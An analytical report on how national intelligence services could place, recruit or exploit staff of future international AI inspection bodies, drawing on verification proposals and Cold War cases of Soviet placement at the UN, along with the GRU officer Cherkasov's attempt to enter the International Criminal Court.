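# National Intelligence Services as an Insider Threat to International AI Inspection Bodies

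## What is an AI inspection body, and what counts as an insider threat to it?

An AI inspection body, or inspectorate, would be an international organisation whose staff check whether states keep an agreement on advanced artificial intelligence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna does this kind of work for nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague does it for chemical ones. AI has no comparable body. A small literature, most of it from 2025 and 2026, proposes designs for one, but it deals far more with chips and cryptography than with the inspectors. National intelligence services would have a strong interest in these inspectors, because an inspector can openly enter buildings that a foreign agency otherwise struggles to get into.

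Governments are still far from agreeing to AI inspections. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for serious incidents, but it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Within a week, President Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI, according to The Star (2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but his reported remarks included no arrangement for checking that either side does so (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

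### What an agreement might limit, and why states would want it checked

Most proposals start from computing power. A company trains a large AI model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the total number of calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), roughly indicates the model's scale. Chips are easier to regulate than data or algorithms because they are physical, expensive and countable.

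The strictest of the detailed designs comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would have covered it. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. A council made up initially of the United States and China would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not yet exist.

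Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, works through a milder agreement with no cap. The two powers would declare large training runs in advance and let a jointly governed secretariat monitor them, so that neither gets a nasty surprise. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a similar arrangement for a wider group of states. Developers notify their own government or a designated international body before they train a highly capable model, and the firms that rent out computing power confirm the notice before granting access. Rules can also cover deployment, the release and use of a finished model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the example of requiring developers, before they deploy a model widely, to test whether it makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain.

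A state that keeps to an AI agreement while its rival secretly breaks it ends up worse off than if neither had signed. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but don't, because neither can rely on the other. Verification changes this by giving each side evidence about what the other is doing.

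Governments used their own spies and satellites to verify several Cold War nuclear agreements. But a satellite image shows only the rough size of a data centre, and the same chips can run a permitted job one week and a forbidden one the next. Espionage might sometimes fill the gap, but Harack and colleagues doubt that states can rely on it, because security practices change, two rivals will rarely have equally good intelligence on each other, and a government that reveals what it has learned may also reveal how it learned it. They conclude that verifying rules on AI development requires the inspected state's cooperation, with intelligence in a supporting role.

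### What inspectors would do at a data centre

Harack and colleagues identify three uses for physical visits. Inspectors would first confirm that the building and all its hardware match what the host state (the state whose sites they are inspecting) has declared. They would re-examine small portions of the hardware after maintenance, or when another party demands it, which is known in arms control as a challenge inspection. They might also make random visits if some checks on what the chips are doing work only on site. Frequent full inventories would be impractical, given that Nvidia alone shipped 3.76 million data-centre processors in 2023.

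Harack and colleagues think it "exceedingly unlikely" that a walk-through would reveal highly sensitive information to someone relying on human senses. That person would see the layout, the hardware and how it connects, which is what the inspectorate sent them to see. This judgement does not extend to the second role they describe, the assessor, who would examine code, data or models inside a tightly controlled facility and judge whether they comply. Daley expects a monitor to ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the training workload. An inspectorate would probably employ people in all of these jobs, and the risk differs from job to job, although designers are working on technical ways to limit what each person sees.

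An agreement signed soon would rely most on human inspectors in its early years, perhaps more than its drafters would like. Baker and colleagues set out six layers of verification: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of the hardware, whereas the layers that depend on people, such as interviews and whistleblower programmes, need relatively little preparation. In the plan by Scher and colleagues, inspectors begin with ongoing physical access to the chips, and visits become rarer only as tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips take over. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, likewise caution in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and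 need more testing.

### Three kinds of inspector

Past treaties have differed on whose inspectors to use. Researchers at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre keep a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses this database to distinguish three models.

In party-on-party inspection, the treaty states send their own officials to inspect each other. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The arrangement lasted thirteen years. In the agreement-established model, the treaty creates a new organisation with its own staff, as the Chemical Weapons Convention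 created the OPCW. In the delegated model, the treaty uses the inspectors of an existing organisation, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with the IAEA.

Bilateral treaties use party-on-party inspectors 95% of the time and institutional inspectors (those of a new or existing organisation) 4.9% of the time. For multilateral treaties, the institutional share is 47.4%. These appear to be shares of mechanisms, not treaties, since 3 out of 61 and 18 out of 38 give those percentages and the denominators add up to 99. A treaty with many separate provisions would therefore count many times. Multilateral treaties use institutional inspectors more often because two states can organise mutual visits but a hundred can hardly all inspect one another, and because a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

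Andersson Sundén and colleagues read this as strong precedent for institutional inspectors in a multilateral AI treaty, and they outline a new organisation modelled on the OPCW. It would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services, backed by on-site inspections, and challenge inspections would start automatically when the data showed an anomaly. The precedent is weaker than they suggest, because 47.4% is less than half. It is also a poor guide to an agreement between Washington and Beijing alone, because the two sides in such agreements have usually sent their own inspectors, and a joint secretariat like the one Daley proposes would be rare.

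### Four ways to work through the staff

An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access uses it against the organisation or those it inspects. The insiders considered here act for a national intelligence service. That service may belong to a rival of the host state and want the host's secrets, or it may be the host's own and want to know where the inspectors are going next.

*Placement* means that a service gets its own officer or agent into the inspectorate, either as an ordinary employee or on secondment, where a government lends an employee and often keeps paying their salary. The person is disloyal from the first day, so checks before hiring might detect this.

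A service can also *recruit* someone who already works at the inspection body. This inspector joined honestly and only later, perhaps after years, accepted money or gave way to pressure, so even perfect vetting at hiring would have found nothing.

In *double reporting*, a staff member passes information to a government as well as to the inspectorate. This person need not be a spy in the usual sense, and may have received no money or secret training. An official on loan who expects to return to the ministry in two years may see regular chats with former colleagues as good manners. The ministry may then give its notes to the intelligence service, and the inspector may never find out.

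In *piggybacking*, a service uses the inspection team's equipment or access to collect intelligence outside the mandate. A government might, for instance, donate power meters for data centres and build a second function into them. The inspectors who install the meters could be entirely loyal. In 1999, American newspapers reported an accusation of this kind about the UN inspections in Iraq.

In practice the four kinds of threat overlap, and a placed officer will almost certainly report to their own government as well as to the inspection body. They still need separate names because they require different defences. A background check won't detect a tampered meter, for example, and a technician who takes the meter apart won't find out which staff are passing information to a ministry.

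Which acts count as a breach also depends on who employs the inspectors. The American inspectors at Votkinsk were US government personnel, and reporting to Washington was their job. When treaty parties inspect each other in this way, placement and double reporting are not offences, and the host's remaining concern is that inspectors will collect more than the treaty allows. Reporting home is a breach only when an international body employs the inspectors and promises the host that they serve nobody else.

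### Where lawful intelligence sharing ends

An inspectorate can still work with intelligence services, and Acton (2014) argues in *International Verification and Intelligence* that the two need each other. States accept international inspectors as legitimate, so inspectors can go on site and confirm or disprove an allegation. National agencies are more flexible and better at finding the first signs of a hidden programme, but they have to share those signs for an inspection to follow. Acton writes that arms control agreements generally permit such sharing, though it remains controversial and carries risks for both sides. It seems to have become more common with the IAEA's investigation of Iran.

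A 2018 case illustrates how intelligence sharing with an inspection body should work. The IAEA's secretariat had received documents on Iran's past nuclear work, and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, complained at the UN General Assembly that months later the agency had not demanded a single new inspection. According to Russia in Global Affairs, the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, replied that the agency uses all the relevant information it has but takes none of it at face value, and sends inspectors only when needed. The lead came through an official channel, the agency's leadership knew who had supplied it, and the agency decided for itself how to respond.

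Placement, recruitment, double reporting and piggybacking lack that openness. The inspectorate does not know that one of its people also answers to someone else, or that someone else is using its findings and equipment. The distinction is less clear when a government that supplies good leads expects to hear what came of them. An inspector who tells that government without authorization has begun double reporting, even if the original tip was lawful.

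An AI inspectorate would be close to this line from the start, because its staff would routinely deal with national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as a separate layer of verification, and Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies help locate the world's existing AI chips.

### What international staff owe, and to whom

The rule that makes double reporting a breach goes back to the UN Charter. Under Article 100, the Secretary-General and the staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government, and they must avoid any action that might reflect on their position as officials "responsible only to the Organization". Member states undertake to respect the international character of the staff's duties and not to try to influence them. The ban on instructions may not cover an inspector who volunteers information to a ministry, but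 the broader duty to the organisation does. A government that places an intelligence officer on the staff breaks its own undertaking, though the article sets no penalty for this.

The Charter would not automatically bind an AI body outside the UN, so that body's treaty would need an equivalent clause, like those in the IAEA's statute and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The standards of conduct for the international civil service are more detailed. A UN commission revised them in 2025, according to ITCILO, the training centre of the International Labour Organization. UN Today's *What the ICSC Standards of Conduct mean for you* calls them unique in covering both the allegiance of staff and the reciprocal duty of governments not to interfere with them. The revised text, the United Nations' *Standards of conduct*, says that behaviour that builds good relations with member states serves the organisation.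 It also says that staff who run projects in a country may at times receive instructions from that country, provided that this does not compromise their independence. This leaves much to the personal judgement of an inspector inside a host state's data centre.

Article 101 of the Charter of the United Nations (1945) makes the highest standards of efficiency, competence and integrity the "paramount consideration" in hiring, and also requires "due regard" to recruiting on as wide a geographical basis as possible. Both requirements would cause difficulties for an AI inspectorate. Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, so hiring for competence favours citizens of the two countries whose intelligence services would have most to gain from an insider. Hiring more widely reduces their share of the staff but gives many more governments a national on it. The Charter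 leaves each organisation to work out how to test for integrity.

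## What could a spy on an AI inspection team take or change?

How much damage a disloyal inspector could do depends mostly on the job. At the simple end, inspectors would visit declared data centres and check a random sample of chips against a registry of who owns which chips and where. They might leave cameras behind to keep anyone from moving the chips between visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes such inspections as technically feasible today, though politically hard. At the other end, an inspector would read the code of a training run before it starts.

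| What inspectors would handle | Who would want it | What could follow from a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cluster layout | Rival governments and companies | A rival learns how large a model the host could train, and in which buildings |
| Power and network records | Rival governments and developers | A rival learns when large training runs start and end; raw network data could expose the model itself |
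| Training code, data and logs | Rival developers and their governments | A rival repeats the result without the failed attempts; personal data in the training set escapes |
| Model weights | Any state or group with enough chips to run the model | The thief uses the model without the developer's safeguards |
| Staff interviews | The host's own service, and foreign services looking for recruits | Retaliation against a whistleblower, or pressure on an engineer |
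| Site security arrangements | Military planners, saboteurs and thieves | A break-in, sabotage or an armed attack |

### What each task gives away

Chip counts are less secret than they sound, at least for whole countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, has also published a study of one of China's largest data centres.

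An inspectorate would add detail about individual sites. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 of the IAEA's tools. One is a hardware inventory report, in which a company lists a data centre's chips, processors, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems. Companies would submit it in confidence, as states do with their declarations to the IAEA. The list of networking equipment would hint at what a cluster is for, because chips need fast links to one another to train a large model together.

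Network records are much more sensitive than power records. A power meter shows roughly how hard the chips are working, while a network tap, which intercepts data passing between chips, could pick up parts of the code and the model. Baker and colleagues therefore want states to vet such devices extensively, constrain what they can do and analyse their data confidentially.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give inspectors the most access. Before any training run between its two thresholds, the inspectorate's staff would get supervised access to all the training code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing, on site. The inspectorate could also ask for copies of the model at any stage, including the finished one. These runs would be small by today's standards, but their code could contain a company's best training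 methods as easily as the code for a large run.

Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. The plan includes access logs and protections against copying, and it bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of the building. However, the inspectorate would share information about declared runs with the American and Chinese governments, so neither would need a spy to get that information.

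Interviews expose people more than technology. An inspector would learn from them which engineer had raised doubts about a training run, and the host country's intelligence service would probably want that name more than any foreign service would. In some countries, the engineer could go to prison if the inspector leaked it.

### Why ideas are harder to protect than weights

A large AI model can fit on a pocket-sized drive, so its size alone doesn't protect it from theft. For example, Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight (publicly downloadable) model in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), has about 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Stored at one byte each, they take up about 1.1 terabytes. But copying a model takes equipment and time and leaves traces, and a guarded facility can watch for all of these.

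A page of notes holds about 3,000 characters, so a model of this size would fill more than 360 million pages, but the idea that made the model good may fit in a sentence. For example, the publicly known idea behind "reasoning" models is to let the model work through problems at length and reward it for reaching answers that a computer can check. An assessor who had spent an afternoon with the code could describe such a method months later, even if the developer had found it only after many expensive failures.

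According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such algorithmic secrets can let a developer train a powerful model with fewer resources, and companies increasingly leave them unpublished for commercial reasons. Protecting these secrets is probably more neglected than protecting model weights. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of how to keep backdoors and hidden loyalties out of AI models, calls this area of security "significantly underdeveloped".

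Bag searches, download logs and the ban on removing storage devices can't stop an inspector from leaking what they remember. The inspectorate might not find out that a leak had happened. If a rival company starts using a method the inspector saw six months earlier, it may have learned it from the inspector, from one of the developer's former employees or from its own experiments, and an investigator would struggle to tell which.

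Ideas are also harder to use than weights. A rival still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to turn a method into a model, whereas stolen weights work once loaded onto suitable hardware. Whoever stole the weights would also escape the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push companies to deploy their models safely, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. One theft of weights would probably do more harm than one leaked method, but the leak is more likely and much harder to detect. A leaked method would mainly help those who already build large models, including both of the states most likely to lead an agreement.

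An inspector doesn't learn training methods by counting chips. The risk that a spy will steal those methods therefore comes almost entirely from assessors who read code and from anyone who interviews engineers in enough depth to understand their work.

### How quickly AI secrets lose value

AI models and many of the secrets about them become outdated quickly. Raschka measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. For each major open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on an index of AI ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier, and several other flagship models were roughly two to six months behind at launch.

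Other measurements give similar or somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI's own index showed an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity skills alone.

On these figures, a spy who copied the best publicly available model would give their government a lead of about three months over anyone with an internet connection. An inspector might gain a longer lead, because Raschka cautions that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and an inspectorate that approves training runs would see models before their release.

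The three-month estimate also depends on continued progress in AI. Stolen weights lose value when somebody trains better ones, so they would stay valuable for longer under an agreement with stricter limits on training. Under the ban that Scher and colleagues propose, nobody could lawfully train better models, and today's best weights might remain the best for years. Training ideas could gain value, since a method that needs less computation would let a cheating state achieve more with a small hidden cluster.

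Other information loses its value slowly, whatever happens to the models. A data centre's power supply, cooling and guard posts may stay much the same for years, and so may their weaknesses. An engineer who spoke to inspectors in confidence remains at risk for as long as the government in question cares.

### False findings, warnings and attacks

A disloyal inspector can do harm without taking any secrets, for example by altering a finding. Leaving an undeclared cluster out of a report would help a cheating host, and recording a violation that never happened could give a rival government an excuse to leave the agreement.

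The IAEA has some protection against a single bad report because it compares three streams of information. Krawec describes these as what states declare, what the agency collects through its own inspections, and everything else, including open sources and information that states volunteer about each other. A false entry in one stream should conflict with the other two. An AI inspectorate could similarly check a chip count against sales records or power use. It would have less evidence for checking an assessor's judgement that a piece of training code uses only permitted techniques.

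An inspector might also obstruct a rival without falsifying anything. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, either the American or the Chinese inspector can withhold approval of a training run or require changes to it. An intelligence service that wanted to slow a competitor could tell its inspector to keep finding problems.

An intern at an AI company went further and sabotaged model training by changing the code, according to a Chinese press report recounted in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on tampering with AI. Few details are public. Inspectors who could only read code under supervision would have much less opportunity to do this than an employee.

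A spy could also warn the host. Random checks work only while the host doesn't know what the inspectors will choose. Suppose one in every hundred server racks at a large site breaks the rules. Inspectors who examine 300 racks at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the spy tells the host in advance which 300 they will examine, that chance falls almost to zero.

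A tip-off would do more to help a host state hide how it uses its chips than how many it has. Moving thousands of chips is slow and conspicuous, but an operator can stop a forbidden training job within minutes. The job leaves mainly digital records, which the host usually controls, whereas handling uranium or plutonium leaves particles that nuclear inspectors can pick up with swabs long afterwards.

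A government could learn of some inspections through official channels. In the plan by Scher and colleagues, the governing council approves challenge inspections, and its American and Chinese members make proactive decisions by consensus. If that rule covers inspections on their own territory, each would hear of an inspection before it began. A spy could still reveal the timing and why the inspectors were suspicious. States outside the council would have more to gain from an informant.

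Finally, inspection records could help someone plan sabotage or a military strike. A planner would want to know which building holds the most chips, what keeps it powered and cool, and who guards it. Inspectors would learn much of this in their ordinary work. Critics of the UN inspections in Iraq alleged that American planners used inspection data for the December 1998 air strikes.

An AI agreement might not clearly separate verification from targeting, even in its written terms. Baker and colleagues note that the known locations of computing clusters could inform enforcement. The agreement described by Scher and colleagues includes disrupting the development of superintelligence if necessary. A state that declares its data centres under such terms might help others choose targets, even if every inspector is honest. Detailed knowledge of a site's power, cooling and guards would add to that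 danger.

### Comparison with nuclear and chemical inspection

Nuclear inspectors mostly verify quantities of material. The physical inventory listings that Krawec describes record the type, amount, form and location of nuclear material at a site. An inspector who memorises such a listing learns something useful to a military planner but acquires no plutonium, whereas an AI assessor who memorises a training method has acquired the valuable thing itself. Nuclear facilities also have secret designs, such as those of uranium enrichment centrifuges, but inspectors can often measure the material without studying the designs closely.

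Chemical inspection is a closer match to AI inspection. A chemical plant's recipe, temperatures and catalysts may be trade secrets, and an inspector checking for banned production could learn some of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a separate annex on protecting confidential information. The stakes would usually be higher for AI, though, because the best commercial models might affect the military balance between great powers. A pesticide manufacturer's process is unlikely to do that, even if a competitor might pay well for it.

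Stolen AI models lose their value faster than stolen nuclear or chemical weapons secrets, as long as AI progress continues. A nuclear weapon design from the 1950s would still help a state that had no such weapons, and an old recipe for nerve agent can still be used to kill people. But a government has little use for a leading AI model from three years ago if it can download a better one for free.

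### How exposed AI companies already are

AI companies have struggled to keep their secrets even without inspectors on site. In a joint advisory on distillation, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accuse six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from leading American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which requires no access to the weights. The agencies believe the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, and that the companies saved considerable time and money.

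The accused companies include Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi. If the accusation is true, copying may explain part of the short lag that Raschka measured, and a secret that nobody could copy might last longer than three months.

Insiders are an established problem as well. US prosecutors charged a Google employee with taking AI trade secrets to start his own company in China, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes better vetting of people with access to sensitive AI capabilities in its agenda for the field. The more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts consulted for the paper ranked a national strategy for deterring state theft and sabotage as the most important priority in AI security. The paper discloses that some of its co-authors work for companies that sell AI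 security services.

The people an inspectorate might hire are already targets. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that a China-aligned group posed as a former White House official and as an employee of the AI company Anthropic to steal AI policy experts' logins. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

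The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a leading model's weights as of December 2025. This is weak reassurance, because neither the thief nor the company would have much reason to publicise a theft. Some companies have committed to protecting weights against insiders and organised criminals, while others have made no public security commitments.

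Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which it could probably stop insiders. Resisting the most capable states would require the fifth level.

A few supervised assessors would probably add only modestly to the risk of theft from American companies, because the companies' own employees and contractors far outnumber them and have much longer to look around. But an employee normally sees one company's secrets, while an assessor could see those of several, perhaps in both countries. Assessors would also add relatively more risk as companies improve their defences, since a spy would then have more reason to go through the inspectorate.

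China might judge the added risk quite differently. Most of the public evidence concerns Chinese spying on American companies, and little of it shows how well American services can already see into Chinese data centres. If they see little, inspections would give them much more than Chinese services would gain, and Beijing would have good reason to worry about who the inspectors are. For both countries, false findings and leaked inspection plans would be new risks rather than small additions to an existing one, because they can arise only once there is an inspectorate.

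## How have intelligence services placed people in international organisations?

The fullest public account of placement is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985), which describes how Moscow got its citizens into UN jobs and controlled them there. According to a footnote on its first page, US intelligence agencies prepared the study for the committee. They were writing about their main Cold War opponent, and they left out anything American services were doing at the UN.

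The study counted 773 Soviet citizens in the UN system in 1984. The UN itself employed 469 of them, in New York, Geneva and other cities. The IAEA had the next largest group, with 69, followed by UNESCO with 59 and the World Health Organization with 51. The agencies judged that about a quarter of the Soviets in the UN Secretariat were intelligence officers, working for either the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, or the GRU, its military counterpart. Many of the others helped part-time, and all of them had to respond to KGB requests. Because the study uses the word "Secretariat" loosely, the quarter could refer to the 469 UN employees, which would mean about 117 officers, or to all 773 Soviets, which would mean about 193. The study gives no separate estimate of intelligence officers at the IAEA.

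Other estimates from the period are higher, partly because they count different people. The FBI believed that 500 of about 1,500 people from communist states at the UN were full-time spies, according to U.S. News & World Report's *At United Nations, a Haven of Soviet Spies* (1985). Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet UN Under-Secretary-General who defected in 1978, estimated that half of the Soviet staff in New York and Geneva had intelligence-related tasks, according to a Cipher Brief article on a declassified British file. All of these figures come from Western agencies or a defector, but even the lowest would make intelligence officers a routine part of the Soviet contingent.

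### How Moscow got the posts

The Soviet government nominated its citizens for UN posts, rather than having them apply themselves, and seconded them to the organisation. The Communist Party's Central Committee approved every name first. The Senate committee's study describes several ways the government then improved its nominees' chances of appointment.

The Soviet government exploited the UN's concern for fair geographical distribution of staff. In 1957, after 20 new members had joined, the General Assembly recommended giving preference to candidates from under-represented countries. The Secretary-General began to publish a yearly report comparing the number of posts each country held with a "desirable range" based on its population, budget contribution and other factors. A country below its range had a good claim to the next vacancy. The Soviet government sometimes stayed below its range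 on purpose so that it could use this claim when a post it particularly wanted came free. An AI inspectorate that considered geography in hiring, as the Charter requires of the UN, would offer the same opportunity.

When Moscow particularly wanted a post, it would put forward a candidate with outstanding credentials. It won the directorship of the Dag Hammarskjöld Library, at UN headquarters in New York, this way. The library gave Soviet staff access to American technical publications, and gave intelligence officers a reason to travel around the United States and meet people who managed much larger technical collections. Hiring on merit does not protect against such a candidate, who may well be the best person for the job.

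When the Soviet Union had no suitable candidate for a UN post, it falsified a CV. The KGB also invented backgrounds for its own officers' nomination forms. The UN Information Office in Moscow then handled the application paperwork. The office was formally part of the UN Secretariat, but the KGB staffed and controlled it, so a recruiter in New York who asked it to confirm a candidate's work history would have been relying on the KGB for the answer.

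Temporary posts provided a way around the normal competition for permanent jobs. Gely Dneprovsky became the UN's chief of personnel in Geneva in 1978, even though the press had already reported his alleged links to the KGB. He could hire people locally on temporary contracts without approval from New York, and he used this power to move Soviet citizens and their allies into important positions. They later applied for the permanent jobs as internal candidates. The Cipher Brief also describes the head of personnel in Geneva as a KGB officer, but both accounts may come from the same defectors.

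Once the Soviet Union held a post, it tried hard to keep it. When a KGB agent in a senior political job went home for a year, a Spanish citizen who had been working under Soviet supervision as a manual labourer filled in until the agent returned. Soviet officials also kept highly qualified candidates from third countries out of consideration so that their own would look better. The Soviet government used political pressure too, holding up a plan to turn the UN's industrial development body into a specialised agency until it was sure that a deputy director's post would go to the Eastern Bloc.

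Soviet staff also used the personnel department's files to find people to recruit, because the files pointed to employees with money problems, possible weaknesses of character or a grievance against the organisation. They could then reward a recruit with a better job, or block the promotion of a colleague who refused to help. One officer placed in the right office could therefore produce several agents. For the same reason, the people who handle staff records at an AI inspectorate would be almost as attractive a target as the assessors who read training code.

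### Why an oath and a UN contract did not stop this

Like all members of the UN Secretariat, Soviet employees swore to act only in the UN's interests and to take no instructions from governments, as the Charter required. But before starting work at a UN office, they had reported to their real boss at the Soviet mission, Moscow's diplomatic post at the organisation.

The mission gave them instructions, reviewed their UN work, assessed their performance and monitored their loyalty. They had to report every contact with a foreigner, including ordinary work meetings. Some avoided meeting Western friends in the UN's coffee shops because they would have to write a report if somebody saw them. They also reported each year on how useful their UN post was to the Soviet Union, and the Foreign Ministry used these reports to plan future placements.

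Soviet employees also depended on Moscow for their pay. They handed their entire UN salary to a finance clerk at the Soviet mission. The clerk gave them back the standard salary of a mission employee of the same rank, plus 10%, and a housing allowance if they lived outside the Soviet compound. The Senate committee traces the practice to the early 1960s, when the Soviet ambassador to Austria complained that young graduates in international organisations earned three times his salary and were buying Western cars. By the 1980s the arrangement brought in about $20 million a year, or roughly $26,000 for each Soviet employee. Other member states funded about 90% of the UN salaries.

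An employer normally has some hold over its staff because it decides their pay and promotions. The UN had little hold over Soviet employees, who served on short contracts and rotated between international organisations and the matching ministry in Moscow, so the Soviet government set their real pay and chose their next job. An employee who defied the UN risked losing a 10% supplement and a posting abroad, while one who defied the Soviet mission risked an entire career. The oath made individual employees responsible for their own independence, though they were poorly placed to insist on it.

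The organisation never systematically tried to enforce its rules against the Soviet government. Western diplomats protested about particular abuses, sometimes successfully. Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar also blocked some Soviet personnel moves, but he needed Soviet support for his diplomatic work, which limited how far he could oppose the Soviet government. The head of an AI inspectorate would be in a similar position with the United States and China if they dominated its governing council.

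Few governments today could copy the Soviet system in full, because it relied on controlling where people lived and whether they could leave the country. A milder version needs only a ministry that decides an employee's next promotion.

### What the placed staff did

Much of the spying had little to do with the UN's work. UN employees could travel in the United States without the restrictions that applied to Soviet diplomats, and their UN identity cards did not show their nationality. Anatoliy Andreyev, an intelligence officer who worked as a UN librarian, met a civilian employee of the US military at a librarians' conference in 1973. They swapped unclassified documents for a year before Andreyev offered money for classified ones. Kirill Chekotillo, a GRU officer in the UN's political department, visited American research institutes while posing as a German who worked for the UN on the law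 of the sea, and collected information about US oceanography.

In 1978 the FBI arrested two Soviet employees of the UN Secretariat who had come to collect film of anti-submarine warfare secrets from an orange juice carton in New Jersey. Their supposed agent in the US Navy was working for the FBI. The two had no diplomatic immunity, as The Cipher Brief explains, and American prosecutors won convictions against them. A third Soviet citizen at the scene had immunity and went unpunished.

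The main benefit to the Soviet Union of having people inside the UN was early warning. The Soviet mission reviewed what each Soviet employee was working on, and the KGB could read some of the UN's coded cables, so Moscow often knew of a proposal while it was still easy to change. The equivalent in an inspectorate would be advance notice of which site the inspectors planned to visit.

The Senate committee gives less evidence on the IAEA. It reports that in the late 1950s the Soviet Union began using posts in the agency's libraries and research offices to gain access to Western equipment, software and databases. It also reports that Soviet staff controlled or monitored invitations to IAEA seminars in the Soviet Union, where intelligence officers could approach the guests. The people it names were librarians, personnel managers and political officials. The study shows that Soviet services wanted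 access to a nuclear inspectorate and knew how to get people into one, but it contains no example of an inspector stealing secrets from a site under inspection.

### Agents from third countries and false nationalities

A service can place people who aren't its own nationals. The KGB recruited citizens of other countries, and Soviet staff at the UN then helped them find jobs there. The KGB also gave instructions to some of the roughly 200 Eastern Bloc employees at the UN. A Senate aide who worked on the 1985 study told U.S. News & World Report that Western officials were less cautious with someone from a friendly country than with a Soviet citizen. The nationalities of an inspectorate's staff would therefore give only a rough idea of which governments had people inside it.

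False passports make the count even less reliable. In June 2022 the Dutch intelligence service AIVD (2022) announced that it had kept a GRU officer out of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, where he was about to start an internship. The court was investigating possible Russian war crimes in Ukraine and in the 2008 war in Georgia. He posed as a Brazilian named Viktor Muller Ferreira, but the AIVD identified him as Sergey Cherkasov, a Russian. Such officers, whom intelligence services call "illegals", live abroad for years under an invented identity and have no visible link to their own government.

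An FBI agent's affidavit for the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Sergey Vladimirovich Cherkasov* traces this identity to a Brazilian birth certificate from 2009, which named a real woman as the mother. She died the following year, and a close relative had never heard of her having a child. Cherkasov arrived in Brazil in June 2010 and had Brazilian identity documents by September. He carried a five-page summary of his invented life, which included a dislike of fish that he blamed on the smell of the port near his childhood home. A friend whose job involved authenticating documents later helped him with missing papers, and he thanked her with a $400 necklace.

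Cherkasov studied in Dublin and then at Johns Hopkins University's school of international studies in Washington. The degree cost more than $119,500 in tuition and other expenses. From January 2020 he applied for jobs at the UN, the International Criminal Court, think tanks, the US government and companies whose work required a security clearance. In March 2022 he drafted a message to his handlers to report that he had "Passed the security checks of ICC". He was to be a junior analyst for six months without pay, so he asked to meet a courier before he left.

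If the FBI's account is right, Russian intelligence spent about twelve years getting a man accepted as an unpaid intern at the International Criminal Court. The AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service, considered the potential threat very high. As an intern, he would have worked inside the building and on the court's computer systems, where he could have collected documents, recruited colleagues and possibly influenced cases. A junior post in an AI inspectorate might be worth similar effort, especially if it could lead to a permanent one.

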